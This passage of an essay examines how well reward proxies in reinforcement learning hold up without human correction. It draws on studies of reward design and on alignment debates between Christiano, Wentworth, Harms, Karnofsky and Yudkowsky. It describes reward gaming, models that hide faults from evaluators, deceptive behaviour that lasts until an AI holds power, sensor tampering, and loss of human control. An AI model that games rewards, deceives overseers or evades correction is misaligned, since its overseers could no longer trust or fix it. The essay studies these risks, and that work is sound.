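Most participants (83 per cent) designed their rewards by judging how good each momentary state was, as this one did. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the algorithm maximises their sum.

The people who wrote these rewards had tested them and thought them good enough to submit. The faults may have survived partly because the writers never saw them. Each training run used a new random layout, and four of the 12 layouts put food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents, the minimum, had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing any of those four. Booth and colleagues take such cases as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a full statement of it.

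All of these results come from one toy world. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a modified version of it for a later study with 11 practitioners, partly because earlier work had shown that people struggle there. The later study therefore can't show how common the struggle is elsewhere.

### Tuning behind losses and algorithms

Losses and training algorithms also owe some of their success to adjustments that readers rarely see. One example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator misclassifies its images as real. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives to the original GAN loss.

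In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven losses on four image datasets. They used nearly the same network design throughout and tried 100 random combinations of settings for each loss. They scored the results by comparing the statistics of generated and real images. Given enough tuning, most of the losses reached similar scores, and none consistently beat one that the inventors of GANs originally proposed.

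Scores still differed widely on particular image sets. On photographs of celebrities, a later loss called WGAN-GP scored 30.0, far better than the early loss at 55.0. On handwritten digits, the early loss did better, scoring 6.8 to WGAN-GP's 20.3. A paper with results from only one of these sets could have reported a clear winner, but which loss won would have depended on the set.

Reporting only the best score adds to the problem, because picking the best of many settings works like best-of-n sampling. If a loss's scores under different settings follow a bell curve, a team that tries 100 settings for its own loss and ten for an equally good rival will on average see an advantage of almost one standard deviation for its own. Lucic and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the whole distribution of scores.

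Even a mathematical justification for a loss may not explain why it works. The inventors of Wasserstein GANs designed their loss to approximate the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. The title of *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) contradicts this rationale, and the paper cites results from Lucic and colleagues in raising the question of whether the loss function matters at all.

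*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the success of PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, to its code. PPO refines an older algorithm called TRPO. Both are designed to keep each update small, so that the agent doesn't move too far from behaviour it has already tried. TRPO limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, while PPO clips the ratio between the old and new probabilities of an action. Many researchers credited PPO's better results to the clipping.

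But the standard PPO code also contained nine other changes that the original paper barely described or left out. Engstrom and colleagues tested four of them in all 16 combinations on two simulated walking robots. Three were necessary for the highest rewards: rescaling the reward, gradually lowering the learning rate, and choosing the network's starting weights in a particular way. They also ran PPO without the extra changes and TRPO with similar ones. The changes made more difference than the choice of algorithm and accounted for most of PPO's advantage.

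Two of the nine changes alter the proxy itself. The code divides each reward by a running measure of how much rewards vary, and it limits rewards to a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. If a designer sets a penalty of 100 for a fall and 10 for a stumble, and the code limits both to 10, the agent learns from the same penalty for both, even though the formula in the designer's paper would still show 100 and 10.

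### How much of the trial and error concerns gaming?

Someone who thinks proxies mostly work could accept all of this and still reject the argument, because engineers may change a reward to speed up training rather than to fix an exploit. For example, a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise may express the goal very well but give an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. If most revisions only speed up learning, most of the discarded rewards were never gamed, and we can infer little about how common gaming is from a long history of revision.

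Much of the evidence fits this objection. The comparison of 5,196 rewards measured success over the whole of training, which favours rewards that agents learn from quickly, and it excluded the most obviously exploitable rewards from the start. Overfitting a reward to an algorithm also mainly concerns how well that algorithm learns from it. Lucic and colleagues studied tuning, and Engstrom and colleagues judged their agents by the reward, so neither experiment could have distinguished gaming from real success. Neither the survey of 24 practitioners nor the accounts of the eight driving groups separate the two motives. The driving groups may have revised their rewards because the car drove badly or because it was hardly learning.

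The 16 submitted rewards that failed to encode the task and the seven driving rewards that score a crash above staying parked do concern gaming itself. They show that experts often write rewards that a capable optimiser could game. But these flaws survived the designers' revisions, whereas the argument is that people find and remove such flaws. The findings are better evidence that first drafts are unreliable than that people reliably correct them.

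The best direct evidence of correction is what Booth and colleagues' participants said as they worked. Half of them pointed out an error at least once before changing their reward. One objected to a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The participant spotted this exploit by thinking about the reward. Yet the reward function this person submitted still gave 0.5 for that state, and in the hardest layouts the best policy under it was to remain there.

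In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), He and Dragan asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. A planning program worked out the car's route directly from the reward, so the experts had no slow learning to fix, and their only reason to revise a reward was that they disliked the driving. In each of four rounds, the experts saw the car in a new traffic scene and revised the reward. The researchers chose the scenes at random, by how close the other cars and obstacles were, or by how much the expert's response would reveal about what the expert wanted.

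The scenes chosen to be revealing led to rewards with the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in scenes held back for testing. Crowded scenes were less useful, probably because the experts had already dealt with the problems they posed. In one of the revealing scenes, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The quality of a finished reward therefore depended partly on which failures its designer had seen. This supports the claim that correction contributes to success, although the experiment used a simplified task and a small group from the researchers' own institution.

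A change made for speed can create an exploit, so the objection is also wrong to treat speeding up learning and preventing gaming as separate jobs. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards with hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the true goal without them. The reward for drinking forever came from such a hint. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of their 19 driving papers. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

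A designer can shape rewards safely, for example by adding reward when the agent moves towards the goal and subtracting the same amount when it moves away, so that going in circles gains nothing. But none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely had such a guarantee. A designer might add an unsafe hint to speed up learning, see the agent circling to collect it, and then change the hint. Simply counting the motives for revisions would not show that the second revision fixed a gaming problem the first one caused.

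A third reason for revising a reward is that designers may learn what they want by seeing a system do something they don't want. For example, a team may think of including passenger comfort only after riding in a car that brakes safely but late enough to frighten them. Knox and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of trial and error, provided that the designers change the reward only to match their new understanding of the task.

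The strength of the argument depends on what "without anyone's help" means. If help includes tuning for speed, there is good evidence that published proxies have had a lot of it. If help means only removing exploits, the evidence is much weaker, because none of these studies counts the rewards that designers gave up after seeing them gamed.

The Hungry-Thirsty sessions allow a rough estimate of how good the drafts were. Thirty participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards each, or about 123 in total. Booth and colleagues compared algorithms using 107 of these, which were the distinct rewards that encoded the task in the easier layouts. So at least 87 per cent of the rewards people tried were already correct in those layouts, compared with 83 per cent of those they submitted.

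In the easier layouts, then, revision did not visibly improve the rewards. It may often be less effective than designers expect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for automating the process, and only four clearly helped. But a first draft is most likely to be right in the easier layouts of a toy grid. A similar estimate for self-driving cars would require the drafts that the eight groups replaced during tuning.

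## The dispute over whether human correction can continue

If proxies have worked well in large part because people kept correcting them, they will keep working well only as long as people can continue to do so. Researchers who worry about advanced AI disagree about how long that will be. Some expect people to keep finding and fixing faults as systems grow more capable. Others expect faults to become too hard to see, or to be found too late to fix.

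Both sides see value in the correction loop. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, grants that trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works well in most technical fields, but he doubts that it will carry over to advanced AI. Paul Christiano, who is more hopeful, concedes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there is probably no reward people would be happy to let an arbitrarily intelligent system optimise as hard as possible. He has more hope for rewards that improve in parallel with the system they train, so his optimism depends on people continuing to correct those rewards.

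### Reasons to expect it to continue

In most industries nobody has to organise the correction loop. Customers complain about a faulty product, the company loses sales if it ignores them, and engineers log and fix the bugs they notice as part of their job. OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update roughly followed this pattern.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers deliberately plan to keep correcting their models. The name comes from the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The paper argues that even if developers never learn to build an aligned model (one that reliably pursues what people want), they can learn to catch a misaligned one and fix it. It therefore recommends that they give top priority to building and testing safeguards that would let them change course.

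Such a plan works only if faults show up while people can still act on them. Christiano gives several reasons to think they will. Developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, which eliminates any system that hides its abilities. Before a system can design molecular machines, people will have seen earlier ones do something slightly less impressive. Developers also keep training as capability grows, so no method has to go from a weak system to a very strong one in a single step. And in almost every field of research, he thinks, checking a result is much easier than producing it, which would let people supervise work they couldn't have done themselves.

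Christiano defended a similar view in the comments under his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). If developers reward a system for actions that should lead to videos people rate as acceptable, the system could earn the reward by making the world good or by tampering with the cameras. Carl Shulman, another researcher, pointed out that Christiano himself had warned of such tampering and had called it the easier option. Christiano replied that most plausible routes to corrupted sensors pass through intermediate stages with recognisable hints of corruption. For example, a system might have to probe a camera's software before it could replace the picture. An overseer, even a weaker AI system, could spot the probing and give it a low reward. "Eventually this will break down," he added, "but it seems quite late."

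In the same exchange, Christiano said that in his median outcome people align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, though a median outcome still leaves room for a great deal of risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that failure to align AI makes the future 10 per cent worse in expectation, but said he had made the number up.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) argues that trying to build a safe superintelligence by trial and revision would be reckless and would probably fail. He disputes only Wentworth's claim that we can know in advance that it must fail.

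Harms imagines a large language model called Yunna, whose thousands of copies work together like a team of a thousand very bright, fast people. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown and reports its own faults. They checked every training example three times, but some are still wrong, so Yunna is only roughly corrigible and could go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. The developers control how many copies run and how fast. They can read its reasoning as ordinary text, they study its internal workings, and they set traps to catch misbehaviour.

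Harms argues that careful watchers might notice a sudden jump in ability and shut the system down, and that a roughly corrigible system would also help by searching for its own faults. He worries most that nobody can define corrigibility exactly. He suggests having the system write about the concept, running the text through a series of paraphrasers, and giving the result to sceptical philosophers and researchers. He says plenty of fields make progress despite similarly stubborn problems.

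Harms is still pessimistic. He puts the chance of ruin at 25 per cent from a capability jump, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about the goal. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. Harms calls this thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a team that avoided one danger were likely to avoid the others too, the chance of escaping all three could be as high as 30 per cent.

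In the comments, Wentworth objects to the idea that Yunna would search for its own faults. He argues that training can favour text that reads like honest self-examination but can't select directly for the examination itself, and that such text is easy to fake. Harms answers with the analogy of a student learning algebra. One correct answer proves little, because the student may be cheating or following a rule of thumb. But a teacher can set harder problems, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles, and each test the student passes is further evidence of understanding.

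Wentworth thinks this approach mostly fails in practice. People tend to misunderstand how the things they observe relate to the things they care about, so they may not even revise their beliefs in the right direction. He also rejects the comparison with other fields. He says markets correct faults that a fair number of customers can recognise, but fields without such a check mostly make no progress or pretend to. Harms is right that varied tests can add up to good evidence, but the teacher in his example already knows algebra and can therefore mark the answers. Developers who can't define corrigibility are less able to judge whether a model has it.

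### How the loop could break

Wentworth's essay starts from the premise that if people can see the problems with AI and keep working on them, they will probably survive. Most of the danger therefore lies in worlds where this correction loop fails. This is a reason for researchers to concentrate on those worlds, but it doesn't show how likely they are, so someone who expects success can accept it. The case for pessimism has to rest on the ways the loop might break. Two familiar ones are a sudden jump in capability and a system that behaves well in order to deceive people. Wentworth spends most of the essay on failures that require neither.

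Wentworth begins with problem-hiding, using the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some bugs, but they also write code that fails silently. The dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble as before, and the company stops learning about errors it needs to fix. Wentworth sees the same pattern in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and developers train the model on those judgements. This removes some faults, but it also favours outputs whose faults people overlook. Because people's blind spots are systematic, training will select for faults they miss even if the model isn't cunning.

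Suppose a model has 100 faults and its evaluators can see 80 of them. Training might remove all 80, leaving 20, or it might remove 60 and disguise the other 20, leaving 40. The model improves in either case, but the next inspection finds nothing, so its developers can't tell which happened. Wentworth calls this kind of training "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes problems less visible. How bad it is in practice depends on how many faults it disguises and whether evaluators have another way to find them.

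One objection is that organisations hide problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth agrees that organisations hide problems, and says the public often learns of them only after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived because twentieth-century technology made it hard for any disaster to kill everyone.

Human correction also fails when people don't know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works as promised, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and someone soon works out how to do it. More testing of the generator would not have helped, because it had no fault to find.

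An AI system might suggest the missing questions, but people would have to judge its suggestions. Wentworth compares these people to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the work is a ritual that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord would need enormous background knowledge to decide between their arguments. He could experiment, but he would be mixing explosives by a procedure he doesn't understand. Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing seems most plausible when the checker already knows the field, as a referee of a scientific paper usually does.

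Some harms take too long to appear for people to correct them early. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only decades of widespread use revealed what it did to people. The problem was eventually corrected, but late correction helps little if the damage is permanent, or if, as Wentworth imagines, it slowly makes people less able to notice that anything is wrong.

Wentworth takes a further difficulty from Christiano and considers it more fundamental. A correction loop needs an evaluator who can recognise the true goal. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't do this, because no quick measurement shows whether Bob's choice will help create the society he wants. Similarly, a police force can quickly find out whether reported crime has fallen, but can't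 so easily find out whether actual crime has. In alignment, Wentworth argues, working out what people want is itself a central problem.

Trial and error sometimes helps with that problem, as when a team learns from a frightening ride to include passenger comfort in its reward. But a passenger feels late braking at once, whereas Bob may never learn that a clever message misled him.

### Better proxies, until the job is too hard

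Correction could also fade gradually. *What failure looks like* describes this in its first story, which Wentworth quotes at length. In the story, society relies on measurable proxies, such as profit for the value a company delivers and people's reported sense of security for good policing. As AI makes these measures easier to optimise, they diverge from what people care about. Companies manipulate their customers, and police forces suppress complaints and hide their failures.

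For a while people keep up by recognising the problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Then the systems grow too complex for human reasoning to repair directly, so repairs require trial and error, which has to aim at something easy to measure. For instance, a city might respond to suppressed complaints by hiring auditors and judge them by how few scandals reach the newspapers. The auditors could game that measure too. Eventually, Christiano writes, millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt to fix the problem, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

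In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people might then be unable to turn back. Once they have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other workforce, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

Shulman doubts that the world would stay in a half-corrected state for long. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation by click-maximising websites. If they could no longer do this, they would go on to lose almost all control of the future. Christiano accepts that the slow decline might look brief to an onlooker, but he considers it the last period in which people could have acted. His essay describes what happens if people fail to align AI, which he doesn't think is the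 most likely outcome.

### Crash tests and first critical attempts

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research, where people can see most problems early, while the stakes are low. Car companies run crash tests, and the results are a fairly good guide to real crashes. Drivers also try new models away from heavy traffic and will probably notice any fault in the steering. If they miss a fault, the usual worst case is a handful of accidents, followed by a recall and a better design.

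Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good test result might mean less for AI. First, a system that seems to have stopped deceiving people may only have become better at it, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping programme. Second, a system may behave well while people are in charge and change once it has power over them, as King Lear's daughters did, and nobody can test that cleanly. Third, when Karnofsky wrote, systems were too weak to show much of the deception that worried him, so he compared the research to studying human medicine in mice. He expected this to change, but feared that by then development would be moving very quickly. Fourth, systems far more capable than people might defeat methods that had worked on systems with human-like abilities.

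In a later post on his blog, Cold Takes, he describes a future in which developers test their systems and react to early problems but still lose control, because safety is hard to measure and competition rewards speed.

A car company can learn from a crash because people are still there to redesign the car. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that some AI failures would leave nobody to learn from them. He writes that developers must therefore get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system so capable that misalignment would kill everyone.

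*AGI Ruin* says that people must succeed on the first critical attempt, but the same passage grants that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. Readers often take the passage to mean that earlier experiments teach nothing. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of often switching between that claim and the claim that people must succeed on the first critical attempt. Christiano agrees with the second claim, but he expects people to learn a lot before they make that attempt.

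Joe Carlsmith (2024) shows in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that having only one chance does not by itself make failure likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water has only one chance to avoid being poisoned, but the risk is tiny. People also got the moon landing right on the first try, after learning enough from similar work at lower stakes. Pessimists about AI therefore have to argue that failure is fairly likely and that safer experiments can't teach people enough to prevent it.

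Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* also argue about how much is enough. In one commenter's example, Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob misses her question by replying that selling paintings brings in money. Another example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications against Germany. When the line failed, France fell and had no second try, regardless of what it had learned from the previous war. But a different commenter observes that Germany's plan for getting past the line was also a single attempt, and it succeeded.

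Yudkowsky thinks the earlier lessons won't be enough because some problems may not appear in weaker systems and others may return after developers have suppressed them with a first patch. He also expects highly capable systems to deliberately look more aligned than they are. If this problem appears after about half of the others, the rest will first arise when systems can already conceal them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked when those problems arose naturally.

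Christiano replies that people can study this kind of deception in advance, and that solving it would let them study the problems that come after it. Sam Marks, quoted by commenters on the 2026 post, suggests that systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise.

Developers can also avoid some critical attempts. Carlsmith ties the idea to the first point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and wants developers to ensure that no single system ever reaches that point. This is harder if people can restrain one powerful system only with other powerful systems, because the whole group might disempower humanity together. He sees better prospects where disaster would require many separate grabs for power over a long period, since people would have more time to notice and correct each one.

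More time helps only if people use it. Christiano thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it's too late. That weakens the argument from ordinary engineering, where much of the pressure to fix faults comes from customers, because customers can't complain about a fault that hasn't affected them yet.

A commenter on the 2026 post gives the Chernobyl reactor as an example of a known fault that went uncorrected. According to the commenter, at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities considered a technical fix too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions. But to obey, the operators needed a value that the control system didn't display and that a computer in another building had to calculate.

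### The facts in dispute

If people can no longer find the faults in proxies, the harm depends partly on how much proxies have relied on correction. Little changes if nearly all of them work as first written, but new ones will fail much more often if many have worked only because people repaired them. A long history of successful repair therefore only partly supports the hopeful side, because it shows both that people are good at correcting proxies and that many proxies needed it.

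The camps also interpret the absence of known exploits differently. A proxy may have gone years without a known exploit because few remain, or because its evaluators can't detect the ones that do. Both explanations fit the record equally well as long as people inspect the proxy in the same way. To choose between them, someone has to estimate how likely people would have been to find an exploit if there had been one.

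A commenter on the 2026 post treats the dispute as a problem in control theory, in which a controller fails if the system drifts off course faster than the controller can correct it. The controller must also detect the drift. The Mars Observer spacecraft failed after vapour built up for 11 months without any sensor showing a problem. Similarly, if evaluators take a month to notice a fault in an AI system and developers take another month to fix it, people have to be able to survive two months of the fault's effects.

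Researchers can measure how often evaluators catch faults today, but not how often they will catch them in future systems. Christiano and Wentworth both think evaluators will eventually miss something important. Christiano expects evaluators to miss the most overt failures, such as corrupted sensors, only at a late stage. Wentworth thinks evaluators are already missing faults, and that training on their judgements makes the remaining ones harder to find.

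## What the survival of a proxy is evidence for

People may have selected a reward because it was robust, so their selecting it doesn't show that it isn't. A rope maker who hangs a weight on every rope and throws away the ones that snap will sell mostly strong ropes, but the test shows only that they hold that weight. Similarly, how much evidence a proxy's survival gives of its robustness depends on how strongly it was optimized, and on whether people kept it unchanged or corrected it after it failed.

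### A thousand proxies

Suppose that, of 1,000 proxies, 100 are robust at every level of optimisation pressure under consideration, 300 work today but will fail under a stronger optimiser, and 600 already fail. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose practitioners drop the proxies that fail. Of the 400 that remain, 100, or 25 per cent, are robust, up from 10 per cent of the original 1,000. All 100 robust proxies survived, but only a third of the other 900 did, so survival tripled the odds of robustness from 1:9 to 1:3.

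Suppose instead that practitioners patch the 600 failures, and that one patch in ten makes a proxy robust while the rest only delay failure until a stronger optimiser is used. All 1,000 proxies now work, and 160, or 16 per cent, are robust. Every surviving proxy in both worlds works today, but under the stronger optimiser 75 per cent will fail in the first world and 84 per cent in the second.

If a fraction q of the patches make their proxies robust, the robust share after patching is (100 + 600q)/1,000, which is 34 per cent at q = 0.4. The share exceeds 25 per cent only when q exceeds 0.25. This threshold equals the robust share among proxies that never needed a patch, because adding a group to a pool raises the pool's average only if the group's average is higher. That is a demanding standard for a patch, but patching yields more robust proxies in absolute terms even at q = 0.1 (160 against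 100), so a team with 1,000 jobs to do may prefer it.

Someone who comes across a working proxy should therefore ask about its own history. If she learns that its makers never altered it but dropped 600 others, it still has a 25 per cent chance of being robust, because dropping the others didn't change it. But she should expect less of the next first draft, which has only a 40 per cent chance of working even today. If she learns instead that somebody patched the working proxy, its chance of being robust falls to 10 per cent.

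In practice she wouldn't know the make-up of the original thousand, so the dropped proxies would matter to her. A field in which 60 per cent of first drafts fail under mild pressure probably also produces many that fail under strong pressure. She can learn more by testing harder. If practitioners could imitate the stronger optimiser well enough to expose 270 of the 300 hidden failures, 130 unpatched proxies would survive, and 77 per cent of them would be robust.

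### The test that prompted the patch

When an unpatched proxy passes a test, that is some evidence that it is robust, because it could have failed. But if people patch every proxy that fails until it passes, robust and fragile proxies all end up passing, so a pass no longer helps to tell them apart.

Musgrave's *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* illustrates the point with a scientist who guesses that a quantity P depends linearly on another quantity Q. She measures P = 3 when Q = 0 and P = 10 when Q = 1, and derives P = 7Q + 3. Her formula fits both measurements because she built it from them. If she then measured P at Q = 2 and got 17, as the formula predicts, that success would be worth explaining.

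If rewarding each target only once stops the CoastRunners boat from circling, the designers have confirmed that the change fixes the exploit they saw. To learn whether the new reward encourages good racing, they would need to test it under conditions that didn't influence its design, such as other tracks or a more capable agent. A reward that experts have overfit to one learning algorithm can likewise work in every run they watch.

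### Why we have working proxies and why each one works

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what selection explains. Hilary Putnam held that realism, the view that our best scientific theories are at least roughly true, is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen answered with a comparison to natural selection. He argued that because scientists discard theories that predict badly, the theories still in use predict well, whether or not they are true. "Only the successful theories survive," he wrote, in a passage that *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* quotes and defends.

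The standard reply is that his answer treats two questions as one. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin points out that strict entry rules explain why the Wimbledon finalists are great tennis players, but not why these particular people are great, and they got through the rounds because they were great. Park, in *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, objects that explaining a theory's success by its survival gets the order backwards, since a theory survives because it first makes true predictions.

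In machine learning, the correction loop can explain why the proxies in use mostly work. It can't explain why the score works in Breakout, which has to do with the rules of the game. Showing that people filtered a set of proxies doesn't refute a specific explanation of why one of them works, and explaining why one works doesn't show that the others work for equally good reasons.

Anyone who explains a proxy's survival by some lasting virtue has to say what the virtue is and check that the proxy has it, even if they mean the explanation only to complement one based on selection. The philosopher Kok Yong Lee says that the two kinds of explanation complement each other in science, and compares them to explaining the elephant's long nose by its genes and by its ancestors' history. *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* objects that explanations complement each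 other only if both are true, which is why nobody thinks the anger of Zeus complements colliding air masses in a full account of lightning.

There may be no further reason why a surviving proxy works. *The Coincidentalist Reply* imagines a customer who asks a company for a psychic and gets Clara, who correctly names the three-digit number he has secretly chosen. He then learns that 100,000 candidates had sent in guesses and that the company picked Clara at random from those who were right. About 100 of them would have been right by luck, so her success needs no further explanation, and he has no reason to trust her with his next lottery ticket. The paper argues that, likewise, once selection explains why science has successful theories, the success of any particular theory may as well be a coincidence.

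The paper acknowledges that scientific theories differ from Clara because they are right repeatedly and predict new things. How closely a proxy resembles her depends on how many candidates were tried and how severe the test was. A program that tries 100,000 reward formulas on one short task and keeps a winner may well have found a lucky guesser like Clara. A second number, chosen after the selection, would expose most of 100 lucky guessers, since each would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right again. Next-token prediction has passed many tests that came after its selection, because developers settled on the loss first and then applied it to far larger models.

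Many working proxies probably survive because they are reliable over a limited range, which is a third explanation besides lasting virtue and luck. Musgrave observes that "All swans are white" serves European birdwatchers well, although it is false because Australasia has black swans. He explains their success by a narrower claim that is true, that all European swans are white. Similarly, average speed on the simulated motorway had a real reason to work for small networks but not for larger ones. The 300 proxies that fail later are also robust over a limited range, and the mistake is to forget the limit. Musgrave adds that scientists typically learn where an old theory holds from the theory that replaces it. In a similar way, designers often discover a proxy's limits when an optimiser breaks it.

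What a proxy's survival is evidence for also depends on what does the selecting. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* (van der Merwe, 2023) contrasts van Fraassen's argument with a newer version by K. Brad Wray, in which scientists' own interests, goals and preferences drive the choice of theories. A reward for a walking robot has to produce a robot that can walk across a floor, whatever anyone prefers. A reward for a chatbot may only have to produce answers that people like, and its survival is then no evidence about the faults they overlook.

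### What a written reward reveals about its designer's goal

A reward formula usually gives a number for every situation, including ones its designer never thought about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat the formula as evidence about the true goal, written by a fallible person who had certain situations in mind, rather than take every number at face value.

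In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that produces this behaviour on the terrain she expects. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. If it takes the reward literally, it drives into the lava.

Their method starts from a model of how designers choose rewards:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\*·φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

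Here w̃ is the set of weights that Alice wrote, w\* is the set that would express what she wants, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. A path through that environment is ξ, and φ(ξ) lists its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, so w\*·φ(ξ) is the path's true worth. π gives the probability of each path when the robot follows Alice's reward. Under this model, the better the behaviour a reward produces in the environment Alice has in mind, judged by what she really wants, the more likely she is to write it. The number β sets how good she is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one of the best.

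Bayes' rule then turns the model round, so that the robot can reason from the reward to the goal:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

Suppose Alice can write only two rewards. One sends the robot on a detour, which loses two points for the extra time, and the other sends it across four squares of grass. If she minds the robot crossing grass, each square loses one point, so the detour reward is worth −2 to her and the grass reward −4. If she doesn't mind, they are worth −2 and 0. With β = 1, the probability that she writes the detour reward is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent, if she minds and 12 per cent if she doesn't. A robot that starts with even odds on whether she minds, and then receives the detour reward, should assign a probability of 88 per cent that she does.

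Alice's reward should not change the robot's estimate of the lava penalty. No path in her environment crosses lava, so her reward is equally probable whether the true goal has a lava penalty of 100 or none.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act on its uncertainty by sampling plausible goals and picking the path whose lowest reward across them is highest. Picking the path with the best average reward would not help, because that amounts to following a single averaged reward. In their grid world, where lava covered about 5 per cent of the test maps, the worst-case robot ran into lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This held even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the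 target.

They also built a version of gaming into the grid. Two sensors always agreed during training, but the test maps included new squares that registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. This imitates CoastRunners, where scoring points did not mean winning. The literal robot went to these squares, while the cautious one went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

The method has drawbacks. A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid an unforeseen pot of gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will be important for the robot to ask the designer follow-up questions. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can represent. They also assume that designers make errors independently, whereas most of the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study tended to make the same error, judging each moment separately.

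In the formula, a new setting in effect joins M̃ each time a team tries the reward there and would have changed it had the behaviour been bad. Years of revision can make M̃ large, so the argument from correction should raise confidence in a reward across the situations people checked, but it gives no support outside them. A capable optimiser can reach unchecked situations within the same environment. The designers of the motorway reward may have thought about ramps, but if they pictured drivers who always try to merge, then their π gave almost no probability to cars that stop there for good.

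### How long a clean record lasts

Even in familiar situations, a record with no failures supports weaker predictions than people tend to expect. Engineers ran into this problem with safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can run one copy of a program for that long before approving it.

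Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what shorter tests can prove. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assume that failures strike at random at a constant rate λ, so the chance of lasting a further time t is e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, and an observer with no prior opinion treats every value as equally plausible. After the clean run, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging e^(−λt) over that density gives

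R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without one. The chance falls to 10 per cent for another 9,000 hours and 0.1 per cent for another million. It stays above 99 per cent for only about the next ten hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is rather unrealistic, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe before the test. In one of their examples, she wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million more. To do so, she must already have given it a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. The test adds only four percentage points, so nearly all of her confidence comes from what she believed beforehand.

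Repairs add to the problem because a fix can introduce a new fault. To be as confident after a fix as they were before the failure, engineers need to know that the fix did no harm, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to learn this except by running the program for a long time without trouble. The relevant clean record of a patched proxy therefore starts largely from its last patch. For example, if a reward has been in use for five years but was changed last month, its record is closer to one month than to five years.

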